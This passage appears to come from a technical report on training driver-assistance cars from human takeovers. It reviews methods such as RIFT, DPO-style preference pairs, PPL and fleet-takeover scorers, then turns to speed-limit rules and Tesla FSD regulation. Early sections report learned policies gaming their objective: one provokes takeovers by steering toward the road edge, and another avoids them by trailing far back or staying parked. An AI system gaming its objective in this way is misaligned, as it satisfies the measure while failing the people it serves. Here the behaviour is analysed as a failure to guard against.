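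Cosine similarity reduces the penalty for needless takeovers, but it suits driving style poorly because it ignores how strong an action is. A car that brakes at a tenth of full force while the person brakes fully gets a perfect score of 1. Many disagreements about style are about strength. Measuring the distance between the two actions would take it into account.

Removing the cost caused the opposite failure. The car in effect learned to provoke takeovers by heading straight for the edge of the road, because the person would then take over and produce the highly valued actions.

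Q-OIL (Q-optimistic intervention learning), a method from Teegavarapu and colleagues, guards against the same danger. It rewards the steps in which a person is in control, so that the robot tries similar actions. If this bonus counted towards the value of earlier steps, it would also reward the mistakes that led to the intervention. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of value. One includes the bonus for the current step and guides the robot's choices. The other leaves the bonus out and supplies all the future values. On a task in which two robot arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the same method without the bonus, and people were in control for less of the training. But Q-OIL needs a separate reward for completing the task, and nobody can write down such a reward for a driving style that suits one person.

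The last row of Huang and colleagues' table also bears on tolerance. The same person supervised the car in two ways, and the car learned to drive much worse when takeovers were rarer and longer. This suggests that an owner who tolerates more before taking over would teach a car less, though the exact difference is uncertain because these variants have no published range of results.

### Many policies without a takeover

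Pronovost and colleagues explain in general terms why avoiding interventions isn't enough. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting for less. If d(s, a) is that share and φ(s, a) is the probability that the person intervenes there, the policy's intervention rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The achievable combinations of shares form a polytope, a many-sided solid, in a space with one dimension for each share. Because the intervention rate is a weighted sum of the shares, the policies with the lowest rate form a flat part of the surface, called a face. This face may be a single corner or a large side containing very different policies.

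The size of the face depends on how the person intervenes. If the person objects to every action except the best one, the face is a single point, and avoiding interventions leads to the right policy. If the person objects to only one bad action in one situation, almost everything else is still allowed. Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative when all the policies on the face are about equally good by the person's own standards, as measured by the largest difference in true reward between any two of them.

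Take a driver who wants a gap of 25 metres to the car ahead but brakes only when the gap falls below 15. Let the driver's dissatisfaction be

((gap − 25) / 10)²

The driver's dissatisfaction is 0 at a gap of 25 metres, 1 at 15 metres and 12.25 at 60 metres. A car that trails at 60 metres never gets a takeover, so by RLIF's standard it drives perfectly. The absence of takeovers would be far more informative if the driver also pressed the accelerator whenever the gap exceeded 40 metres. To avoid takeovers, the car would then have to stay between 15 and 40 metres, where the dissatisfaction is at most 2.25.

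Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever the face contains more than one policy, any rule for choosing one will be wrong for some possible reward. For example, a second driver might want a gap of 40 metres but, like the first, brake only when it falls below 15. The two drivers would leave identical records, so no software could determine from those records which gap to keep.

### Staying close to the factory policy

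Pronovost and colleagues' repair is to use what the machine already knows. Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) ]

The first term penalizes interventions, and the second penalizes moving away from the earlier policy π₀, which in a car would be the factory controller. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities, and it is zero when they agree. The factor γ makes later steps count for less, and ω sets how strongly the second term keeps the new policy close to the old one. The software solves this by residual Q-learning, with the intervention penalty as the residual reward.

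When ω is very small and avoiding every intervention is possible, the method first rules out policies that cause interventions, then picks the remaining one closest to the old policy. RLIF does not favour closeness to the old policy. It corresponds to treating all intervention-free behaviour as equally good and spreading the choice as evenly as possible.

For a single choice, RIFT multiplies each factory probability by exp(−φ/ω) and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The table applies this to the driver who wants 25 metres, with an invented factory policy and ω = 0.2.

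| Gap | Takeover | Dissatisfaction | Factory policy | Avoiding takeovers only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | yes | 1.69 | 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 20 m | no | 0.25 | 35% | 25% | 58% |
| 25 m | no | 0 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| 40 m | no | 2.25 | 4% | 25% | 7% |
| 60 m | no | 12.25 | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| **Average dissatisfaction** | | | **0.98** | **3.68** | **0.51** |

Both methods almost eliminate takeovers. But the method that only avoids takeovers makes the driver nearly four times as dissatisfied as the factory policy did, because it keeps a 60-metre gap a quarter of the time. RIFT roughly halves the driver's dissatisfaction.

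The improvement depends on the factory policy. RIFT now favours 20 metres because the factory policy already ranked it above 25, and the driver has expressed no view on either. If the factory controller had always trailed at 60 metres, the driver would never have taken over and RIFT would have left the gap there. The method keeps a roughly right controller from drifting, but it can't discover a preference that the driver never shows through a takeover. In a real car, this driver might well use the lever that sets the gap, so the software should learn from settings as well.

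Pronovost and colleagues tested the method with simulated supervisors. In one version of a spacecraft landing task, the supervisor stopped the craft only if it was descending too fast near the ground. RIFT learned to land, but RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, much as a car could avoid takeovers by staying parked.

They also made the supervision worse in several ways. The success rates show how much each method depends on good timing.

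| Supervision | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Interventions 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Interventions 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 99% of the moments that call for an intervention missed | 20% | 95% |
| Needless intervention in 90% of attempts | 67% | 91% |
| Needless intervention in 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |

RIFT is hardly affected by late or missing interventions, which we should expect from drivers who react slowly or look away. Needless interventions do more harm because each one ends the attempt, so the software gets no data on what would have followed.

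Another test confirms how much the result depends on the old policy. The researchers trained a starting policy only to avoid interventions, so it had no other information about the task. This policy succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT didn't meaningfully improve it.

There is still little evidence to support using RIFT in cars. No human took part in the experiments, and training generally took 2.5 million steps. At ten decisions per second, that is about 69 hours of driving, during which the driver would have to supervise a policy that was still changing. But the main idea, penalising departures from the factory settings, needs much less data than the full algorithm. A manufacturer could add this penalty to any of the simpler methods and get some of the same protection.

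### Fewer requests in a simulated taxi

The parked car shows that few takeovers can be a bad sign. In the experiments in *Adaptive Driving Agent* (Goldman, Harounian and colleagues, 2020), however, requests for changes fell while the car kept driving normally. The 94 participants rode as passengers in a simulated taxi in San Francisco. They couldn't take over, but they could use a tablet to ask for changes such as a higher or lower speed, a larger gap or more comfort. An experimenter translated each request into technical settings.

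The study had three stages, with different people in each:

- The first 30 participants rode in a calm and an active style that the researchers had chosen. They made 21.1 requests each on average.
- The next 30 chose one of three styles that software had derived from the first group's final settings. They made 12.2 requests.
- The last 34 also chose a style, and the car then adjusted it during the ride. They made 7.4 requests.

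Both reductions are statistically significant. In the third stage, a neural network predicted discomfort up to 2.5 seconds before a request. The software then looked up the nine most similar situations in its records and made the change people had most often asked for in those situations.

This avoids the parked-car problem because the software copied changes that people had wanted, including requests for more speed, instead of minimising requests. Passengers could also use the tablet to object in both directions, like the driver who brakes below 15 metres and accelerates above 40. Asking took less effort than taking over a car, so silence was better evidence of approval, although each request in the first stage paused the ride while the experimenter asked what the passenger meant.

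The results still depend on treating silence as approval. Goldman and colleagues trained the network on the assumption that passengers who asked for nothing were comfortable. They also report that the car made an average of 19.7 changes of its own per passenger, and that passengers accepted 16.2 of them. A change counted as accepted if the passenger didn't ask to reverse or alter it. Some passengers may not have noticed a change, or may not have thought it worth a request.

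The questionnaires offer a partial check. Passengers rated how well the corrections matched what they had meant at 8.1 out of 10 in the first stage, 7.9 in the second and 8.6 in the third. Requests fell sharply while this rating rose only slightly. A better check would have been to pause after a few randomly chosen changes and ask passengers whether they had noticed each change and wanted to keep it.

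## Treating a takeover as a comparison between two manoeuvres

A penalty for takeovers teaches a car what to avoid, but not what to do instead. The recording of a takeover seems to provide this missing information, because it contains both the car's plan and the driver's action. Several research groups therefore turn each takeover into a pair of manoeuvres and label what the driver did as better than what the car was about to do. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls this a "zero-cost preference pair", since nobody has to compare recordings.

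The pairs also suit a training method that already works well for chatbots.

### From a pair to a new policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for language models, where people compare two answers to the same question. It assumes that someone prefers action a to action b with the probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the person's reward and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is 50% at zero, 73% at one and 88% at two. The older approach first estimates r from many comparisons, then trains a policy to maximise it without moving too far from the old policy π₀. The best such policy multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. RIFT does the same with its intervention penalty, using ω where this formula has β.

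Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this rule backwards. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be

r(a) = β · log( π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) + β · log Z(s)

As in residual Q-learning, Z cancels when the software compares two actions. With w for the preferred action and l for the rejected one, the software can train the policy directly by minimising

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(w | s) / π₀(w | s) ) − β · log( π(l | s) / π₀(l | s) ) )

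The expression inside σ is the margin by which the policy favours the preferred action more than the old policy did.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry and can carry on, brake or change lanes. It carries on, but the driver takes over and brakes. The table shows how the policy changes as it trains on this single pair, with β = 1.

| Stage of training | Carry on | Brake | Change lanes | Margin | Loss | Weight of the pair |
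|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Later | 38% | 52% | 10% | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Later still | 19% | 72% | 9% | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The weight in the last column, σ(−margin), sets how strongly the pair affects the next update, so training concentrates on pairs the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could ruin a language model.

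Because the weight shrinks but never reaches zero, training on takeovers can teach the car to brake too often. Suppose the driver brakes on one approach in five and lets the car carry on in the other four. Those four approaches produce no pairs, so every pair in the data favours braking. With enough training, the car would brake every time. Only pairs that favour carrying on could prevent this, and takeovers don't produce them.

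Steering and pedal positions cause another difficulty because they vary continuously. A policy usually models such actions as a bell curve around an average. If the average steering is 0 and the driver steers 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two actions differ by 0.1² / (2σ²), where σ is now the width of the curve. The difference is 0.5 at a width of 0.1 and 50 at a width of 0.01. As a policy becomes more certain during training, its curve narrows, and small disagreements produce very large, unstable updates. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* avoids this by using only the average action, which it pulls towards the human's action and pushes away from the rejected one.

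### A program in place of the driver

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used pairs of manoeuvres from takeovers to train an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. They avoided the problem with continuous actions by having the model choose from 4,096 ready-made trajectories and from short lists of throttle, brake and steering settings.

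In the driving simulator CARLA, a rule-based program called PDM-Lite stood in for the driver, and no human took part. It reads the exact positions of roads and vehicles from the simulator, so it doesn't depend on cameras. It runs in the background and takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering command differs from the model's by more than 0.2.

Each round of training has two steps. The model first imitates the program's driving, mixed with the original demonstrations. It then trains on pairs in which the program's action is preferred and the model's own most probable action is rejected. Liu and colleagues call this second step DPO, but they use a variant named SimPO, which has no old policy in its formula:

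loss = −log σ( β · log π(w | s) − β · log π(l | s) − γ )

The constant γ sets the minimum lead that the preferred action must have. The loss is also adjusted so that a pair has no further effect once the model ranks the program's action first. In the lorry example, training would stop soon after braking ranked above carrying on. This limits how far a single takeover can move the policy, which is sensible when the takeover may have been a whim.

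The researchers tested the model on 220 simulated routes. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| Training in the first round | Driving score | Routes finished on time without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Pairs only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Imitation, then pairs | 65.85 | 34.88% |

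Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes good actions more likely without suppressing bad ones, while training on pairs alone is too hard for a model that can't yet handle the situation. This is plausible, but the evidence that both steps are needed is weak. The model trained with both finished only about four more routes than the one trained on pairs alone, a difference that chance could easily produce.

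Repeating the cycle helped more. After four rounds, the driving score reached 71.39 and the share of faultless routes reached 40.83%. Further rounds brought no improvement. PDM-Lite scores 96.25 on the same routes. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the original model, which among other things doesn't recognise the state of traffic lights.

### Labels for the moments around a takeover

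A pair describes a single moment, but the mistake behind a takeover usually lasts a second or more. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) copies each label forward in time. Its method, PPL, predicts where the car would go over the next second if it repeated its current action, and shows the supervisor this path as a line of dots. If the path ends in a crash, the supervisor takes over.

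Suppose the car is heading straight for a cone and the supervisor steers left by 0.3. PPL records this as better than going straight, both at the current position and at the next few predicted ones. The car never reaches the predicted positions because the supervisor steers away, so ordinary recordings of takeovers would contain no corrections for them.

The number of predicted positions, L, involves a trade-off. Closer to the cone, a driver would have to steer harder than 0.3, so the copied label gets less accurate with each step. Cai and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the policy's shortfall compared with the human grows at most in proportion to

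√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

The term ε is the error left over from training. A larger L increases δ_pref, the inaccuracy of the copied labels, but reduces δ_dist, the mismatch between the labelled situations and those the car gets into on its own. In the driving simulator, an L of four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best.

With a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 steps, about 2,900 of them under human control. The session took 12 minutes. The best competing method reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human control, and Expert Intervention Learning reached 1%.

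In tests with a simulated supervisor, the full method succeeded in 81% of drives, compared with 42% for imitation without pairs and 4% for pairs without imitation. When the researchers replaced the rejected actions with random ones, success fell to 38%, so the model does learn from the rejected actions. But PPL treats every correction as the right one, and its supervisors could see the car's planned path, whereas a commuter can't and so takes over later.

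Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, add labels for the second before the takeover. Their system, TakeVLA, builds on SimLingo, a driving model that writes a short sentence about the situation before choosing its trajectory. The expert hasn't acted yet during that second, so there is no better action to copy, but the software can use the reason for the takeover to write a better sentence. For example, "Stop now to avoid a collision" replaces a milder sentence about slowing down behind the car in front. Because SimLingo's driving depends on its sentences, the new labels lead it to react earlier.

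TakeVLA doesn't use pairs. Gao and colleagues argue that preference training only fits the model to actions the expert has already shown, so they rebuild two seconds of each scene, let the model try eight responses, and reward those that avoid a collision and stay near the expert's path. After three rounds, the driving score rose from 84.79 to 89.72 and the average time to collision rose by 11.76%. In the first round, the labels for the second before the takeover increased the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, the largest contribution of any single component.

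PDM-Lite served as the expert here too, and its actions are not always better than the model's. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) collected moments shortly before collisions and calculated what would have happened if the car had followed PDM-Lite's plan from there. A "non-negligible fraction" of these plans still ended in a crash. PDM-Lite mostly responds to danger by braking fully along its original path, without checking that this is enough to avoid a collision. The method therefore also tries paths shifted to the side and, at junctions, several lower speeds. It uses a plan as a training target only if the calculation shows no collision, and falls back on full braking if no plan passes. Starting from the same SimLingo model, this raised the driving score by 5.0 points, about as much as TakeVLA did.

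### Where real takeovers break the comparison

A person is a less reliable expert than PDM-Lite. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied takeovers from production vehicles driven by customers or safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. At each takeover, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. Of the raw recordings, 35.8% involved navigation (such as a missed right turn), 33.5% lane changes and 22.3% obstacles. After discarding recordings with missing data or jumps in position, the researchers were left with 11,162 takeovers.

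The driving model in these cars plans 32 trajectories, each six seconds long, and follows the one it rates highest. It repeats this ten times a second, so it carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan before replacing it. Treating a takeover as a comparison between two manoeuvres would therefore mean rejecting a six-second manoeuvre that the car never completed. That manoeuvre might have gone well, or the car might have corrected it half a second later.

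The trajectory labelled as preferred is also doubtful. If the driver takes over two seconds into a six-second recording, the first two seconds show the car's driving and the last four show the driver's. Labelling the whole recording as good would include the two seconds that made the driver step in. Because drivers react late, the part they do drive may be an emergency correction rather than their preferred driving style.

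The driver may also have taken over unnecessarily. Zhong and colleagues point out that a manoeuvre isn't unsafe just because an expert disagrees with it, and a nervous driver's disagreement is even weaker evidence. If the car was about to make a good lane change, training on the comparison teaches it to avoid such lane changes.

### Shifting the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues treat the recording as raw material for better training targets. For each moment before a takeover, they build a set of candidate trajectories, some of which begin the driver's correction earlier. If p(k) is the recorded position k seconds from now, the shifted trajectory is

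p(k + Δ) − p(Δ)

for shifts Δ of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. The subtraction makes the new trajectory start at the car's current position.

In an invented example, the car is driving at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian 55 metres away. The driver takes over after two seconds, brakes at 5 m/s² and stops just in time.

| Shift | Braking starts after | Car stops after | Distance to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
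| None (recording) | 2.0 s | 52.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 45.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 37.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 30.0 m | 25.0 m |
| 2.0 s | 0 s | 22.5 m | 32.5 m |
| 2.5 s | already braking | 15.6 m | 39.4 m |

The last trajectory starts at 12.5 m/s, although the car is still travelling at 15 m/s. Ren and colleagues allow a trajectory's starting speed to differ from the car's by up to 5 m/s, and its direction by up to 30°. To stop within 15.6 metres from its real speed, the car would have to make an emergency stop, braking at 7.2 m/s².

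Shifting also keeps the driver's braking as hard as it was. A car that began to brake at once could stop in the same place as in the recording by braking at 2.1 m/s², but the shifted versions brake at the full 5 m/s² and stop earlier. That is good enough for avoiding a collision, but a driver who braked hard only because they started late would not get the gentler stop they probably wanted. The Porsche algorithm, which stretches a correction instead of moving it, at least spreads the change over a longer distance.

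Some shifted corrections fail because they no longer fit the road. If the driver steered around a kerb on a curved ramp, the same steering two seconds earlier would take the car off the road. The set of candidates therefore includes the model's own 32 plans and three randomly stretched or compressed copies of each. These give the software an alternative when an early correction doesn't fit, or when the original plan was fine and the takeover was unnecessary. With the recording itself, the set has 134 candidates.

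### A score without pairs

Ren and colleagues train a second network, the scorer, to choose among the candidates. They adapted its treatment of takeovers from a paper on robot arms, *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Xia and colleagues note that a robot can't go back and try a second action in exactly the same situation, so it can't collect true pairs. They instead use unpaired labels, which mark actions in the ten steps before an intervention as undesirable and all others as desirable, without comparing any action to a particular alternative. Training makes desirable actions more likely than under the old policy and undesirable ones less likely.

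The scorer learns what good driving looks like from ordinary driving and from what people did after taking over. For these moments, it has to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recording. For any moment up to six seconds before a takeover, this requirement counts only a tenth as much, and an unpaired label lowers the recording's score relative to the alternatives:

loss = log( 1 + exp( s_recording − s_alternatives ) )

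Here s_alternatives is the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over the other candidates. Suppose the recording scores 1 and three alternatives score 0, 1 and 2. Then s_alternatives is 1.31 and the loss is 0.55. If the recording's score drops to 0, the loss falls to 0.24.

The takeover label doesn't identify which alternative is right. Training also raises the alternatives' scores, since this lowers the loss, and about two-thirds of the increase goes to the one that already scores 2 because it resembles good driving elsewhere in the data. The model therefore learns from the takeover that the car's manoeuvre was probably wrong, but learns what to do instead mostly from millions of ordinary driving moments.

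The six-second rule is crude, though. A recording that starts half a second before a takeover is still labelled undesirable, even though 5.5 of its six seconds are the driver's own correction. Six seconds before the takeover, the car may have been driving faultlessly.

To limit the damage, Ren and colleagues use the best candidate instead of the recording as the training target only within those six seconds, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. This threshold is low, since a lead of 0.1 means that the scorer assigns the candidate a probability about 11% higher. Even so, they replaced only 34% of the recordings before takeovers. They then use the resulting targets to retrain the part of the driving model that plans and selects trajectories. The scorer is used only during training, so the car needs no extra computing power.

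### Paired and unpaired labels on the same scenes

To test the retrained model, the researchers rebuilt 596 scenes from takeovers they had kept out of training. They used 4D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a moving scene so that software can show what the cameras would have recorded from a different position. A run succeeds if the planned trajectories are valid and the car hits no vehicle, obstacle or kerb. The table gives success rates for the 587 scenes that ran without technical faults.

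| Situation | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| **All scenes** | **70.87%** | **75.30%** | **81.60%** |

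Direct imitation, which copies the recordings as they are, did better than the deployed model overall but failed in five more cut-ins. A cut-in leaves little time to react, so copying late corrections may do the most harm there. The new method passed 37 more scenes than direct imitation, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 11 percentage points for the difference.

A separate comparison kept the rest of the method and changed how the scorer learned from takeovers or when its choices replaced the recording.

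| Version | Recordings replaced before takeovers | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Paired labels | 29% | 76.31% |
| No preference labels | 40% | 77.16% |
| Unpaired labels | 34% | 81.39% |
| Unpaired labels, replacement whenever a candidate scores higher | 78% | 79.36% |

Using the paired labels, which were modelled on those in TakeAD, did no better than using no preference labels. Because these labels treat the recording as the preferred half of each pair, the scorer tends to favour it even when the driver reacted late. The unpaired version passed 30 more of the 591 scenes than the paired one. This is good evidence against pairs of this kind, but not against every use of pairs. In PPL, for instance, the preferred half is a single human action and contains none of the car's own driving.

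The size of the gain is less certain. Success varied from 73% to 81% depending on the number of shifts and random copies. Increasing the shifts from one to three added only 0.7 points, and increasing them from three to five added another 5.6. Ren and colleagues compared these settings on the same scenes they used for the main result, so the best setting's lead may be partly due to luck.

The surrounding traffic in the rebuilt scenes also follows its recorded path whatever the car does. If the car now stops earlier, the vehicle behind may run into it even where a real driver would have braked, and an oncoming vehicle can't make room. All the scenes come from takeovers, so the test can't show whether the retrained model became worse at ordinary driving.

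### From a fleet to one driver

These systems pool takeovers to make a single model more competent. Their tests count collisions and completed routes and give little weight to comfort, so a car that follows at 20 metres and one that follows at 30 get the same result. In a scene with a pedestrian, Ren and colleagues' deployed model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier, at 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how any particular driver likes to brake.

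Pooling pairs from different owners can even hide a preference. Suppose two owners dislike how the car carries on behind a lorry. One always brakes to leave more room, and the other always accelerates to overtake. Carrying on is the rejected manoeuvre in both owners' pairs, so a shared model learns to brake on some occasions and accelerate on others, and each owner gets the wrong manoeuvre about half the time.

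To learn a style, the software would have to record who was driving and choose different takeovers. *DRARL* (2025) describes a method that looks for the cause of each takeover and identifies "casual" ones, which no nearby road user caused. It recognised 2,221 of 2,400 frames from casual takeovers (92.5%). Learning a driver's taste should start with these takeovers, since a driver who takes over on an empty road may simply want to go faster, although a developer who wants a safer car can discard them.

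The scorer would also need a different standard for each driver, because it currently learns a single standard from everybody's driving. *Drive My Way* shows one way to do this. It condenses a questionnaire about a driver's background and habits into a list of numbers, which it trains to match a similar list computed from that person's driving. The driving model receives the numbers as an extra input. A classifier assigned 92% of the simulated drives to the right group of drivers for two drivers from the training data, and 83% for two new drivers.

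One driver produces far too little data to train a scorer from scratch. The Porsche commuters made a preference intervention about every three minutes, and at that rate one driver would need roughly 590 hours at the wheel to produce 11,162 of them. Starting from the fleet's scorer and adjusting a small part of it would be more realistic. *Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a driving model, retraining only its last stage on each person's manual driving. The study's 50 participants drove the same simulated routes several times, which makes it possible to separate a person's style from the effects of the road and chance.

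Their results suggest that the task is hard. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated drives by the same person had a similarity of 0.941, and drives by different people had a similarity of 0.681. Retraining raised the model's similarity to its driver from 0.665 to 0.680, which is no higher than the similarity between different people. Even so, participants preferred the retrained version in 76% of comparisons on one route and 72% on the other.

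Both systems learn to imitate manual driving, but the driver may want an automated car to drive differently. Researchers could use the recordings of the 17 commuters for a first test of learning from takeovers instead. They could adjust a shared scorer to each driver using data from the first days of the week, then check whether it predicts which of the car's speeds that driver corrects on the remaining days.

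## Limits on what the car should learn from its driver

A scorer that predicted every correction perfectly would also predict the illegal ones. About two-fifths of the Porsche commuters' preference interventions took the car above the speed limit. A car can easily infer a preference for speeding when the driver repeatedly speeds in the same places, but that does not mean the car should act on it.

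### Who answers for a learned speed

The argument for following the driver is that the driver is responsible, since at Levels 1 and 2 the car only assists. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the notice that opened an investigation by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), into Tesla's Level 2 system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), calls the driver "fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws. Ordinary cruise control already holds 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if the driver sets it to, and a car that remembers the setting only saves the driver from entering it again.

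Exceeding the detected limit can also be sensible. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, gives two reasons for an adjustable speed margin in Tesla's system: the car may have misread the limit, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt faster traffic. Misread limits also caused some of the commuters' interventions.

But learning changes what the driver is responsible for. A driver who accelerates to 60 km/h at six in the morning has looked at the road and chosen that speed. If the car repeats it at eight, when children are walking to school, nobody has decided that it suits the new conditions. The driver can still brake but must first notice the problem, and participants in the Porsche simulator study complained about speeds they couldn't explain. People outside the car also bear part of the risk, but they can't take over, so a reward function inferred from takeovers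 leaves out their interests.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a car can respond to the accelerator at any speed without storing speeds above the limit. The driver then has to choose the higher speed again on each trip, with another press or click.

### Speed limits in European rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the main set of international rules for Level 2 systems, makes a similar distinction. It applies to systems that control both steering and speed, so it doesn't cover a speed-only function like Porsche's. The driver may set a maximum speed, and the car has to show a visual signal whenever it exceeds the detected speed limit. When the detected limit drops below the current maximum, the maximum drops with it. After the driver releases the accelerator, the system returns to the current maximum. The system may not let the driver set "a default offset"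 above the limit.

The speed provisions don't mention learned speeds, but an approval authority would probably object to a car that stores a speed above the limit and applies it by itself on the next trip, because this has the same effect as a default offset. Learned speeds below the limit are less of a problem, although the regulation normally restricts sideways acceleration in bends to 3 m/s². On a roundabout with a radius of 20 metres, the maximum is therefore about 28 km/h, even if the driver has repeatedly pressed the accelerator there.

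Lane changes have a tighter limit of 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration beyond what the road's curve requires. At that limit, moving across a 3.5-metre lane on the smoothest path takes at least 3.7 seconds, so the car couldn't learn to make three-second lane changes even if the driver prefers them. Following distance is less restricted, and the car may keep a time gap under two seconds if it permanently displays the gap setting or tells the driver about the short gap when the system first activates on a trip.

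Amendments to the regulation became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). In spring 2026, regulators were reviewing further changes, including hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

New cars in the European Union must also have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and reacts when the driver exceeds it. In a draft of the technical annex marked up by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the system displays the limit and either warns the driver or controls the car's speed. The EU set a deadline of 31 December 2025 for assessing how well the different kinds of system work. Its technical rules only require the systems to assist drivers, who can override them and exceed the limit. But a car that learned to speed at a particular place could set off its own warning each time it drove there.

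Manufacturers can ask for exemptions, and Tesla has done so. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved a European version of its system that let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the detected limit, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Traficom acknowledged that this "enables intentional speeding". *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September a Belgian safety group found that the system sped in 55% of the 30 km/h zones it tested in Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. A car at that speed has more than twice the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h.

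Tesla's defence is that the car keeps pace with other traffic. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, its safety case for the exemptions, includes 708 European driving samples in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. This is relevant to the worry about obstructing others, but it shows only that the others were speeding too. It doesn't support a learned speed on a road with no traffic to match.

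ETSC argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the margin is illegal. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut it to 10%, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further changes first, as Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

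### Speed profiles in the United States

RDW says the American version of Tesla's system is not comparable with the European one. American owners can choose among driving profiles, from a slow one called Sloth to a fast one called Mad Max. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted by The Autopian, the car's speed depends on the profile, the speed limit and surrounding traffic.

NHTSA asked Tesla for information in October 2025 after drivers reported that the Mad Max driving profile could exceed posted speed limits. According to Claims Journal (2025), the agency also said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for complying with traffic laws. NHTSA's formal request that followed, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), defines the suspected defect in terms of red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings, and doesn't include speeding or the driving profiles.

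In its investigation, NHTSA is examining whether the system's unexpected actions leave the driver too little opportunity to supervise it. A driver can be formally responsible for a manoeuvre but have no time to stop it. The same question would apply if the car surprised the driver by choosing a speed it had learned.

The argument from responsibility does not apply when there is no driver. In October 2026, NHTSA opened *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) to consider a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which run an automated driving system. The review covers about 1,000 vehicles, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate the allegation.

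### Disturbance in the traffic behind

A legal preference can also burden others. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, studied how unnecessary takeovers affect the cars behind. They had 48 people drive in a simulator, first manually and then with an aggressive and a conservative automated system. The car ahead slowed near roadworks and sped up again, and drivers could take over whenever they wanted. Those who arrived within three minutes without breaking the rules earned a cash bonus.

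The researchers report 34 takeovers in 48 automated drives, although two automated drives per person should have given 96 drives. Nineteen of the takeovers happened with the conservative system and 15 with the aggressive one. Time pressure may explain part of that difference.

In 29 analysable cases, the takeover was modelled as the result of accumulated dissatisfaction. Every tenth of a second, the model multiplies the mismatch between the car's driving and the driver's own by a rate that varies between people, then adds the result, plus some random noise, to a running total. The driver takes over when the total crosses a threshold. With invented values of 1 for the rate and 60 for the threshold, a mismatch of 0.2 leads to a takeover after 30 seconds, and a mismatch of 0.4 after 15.

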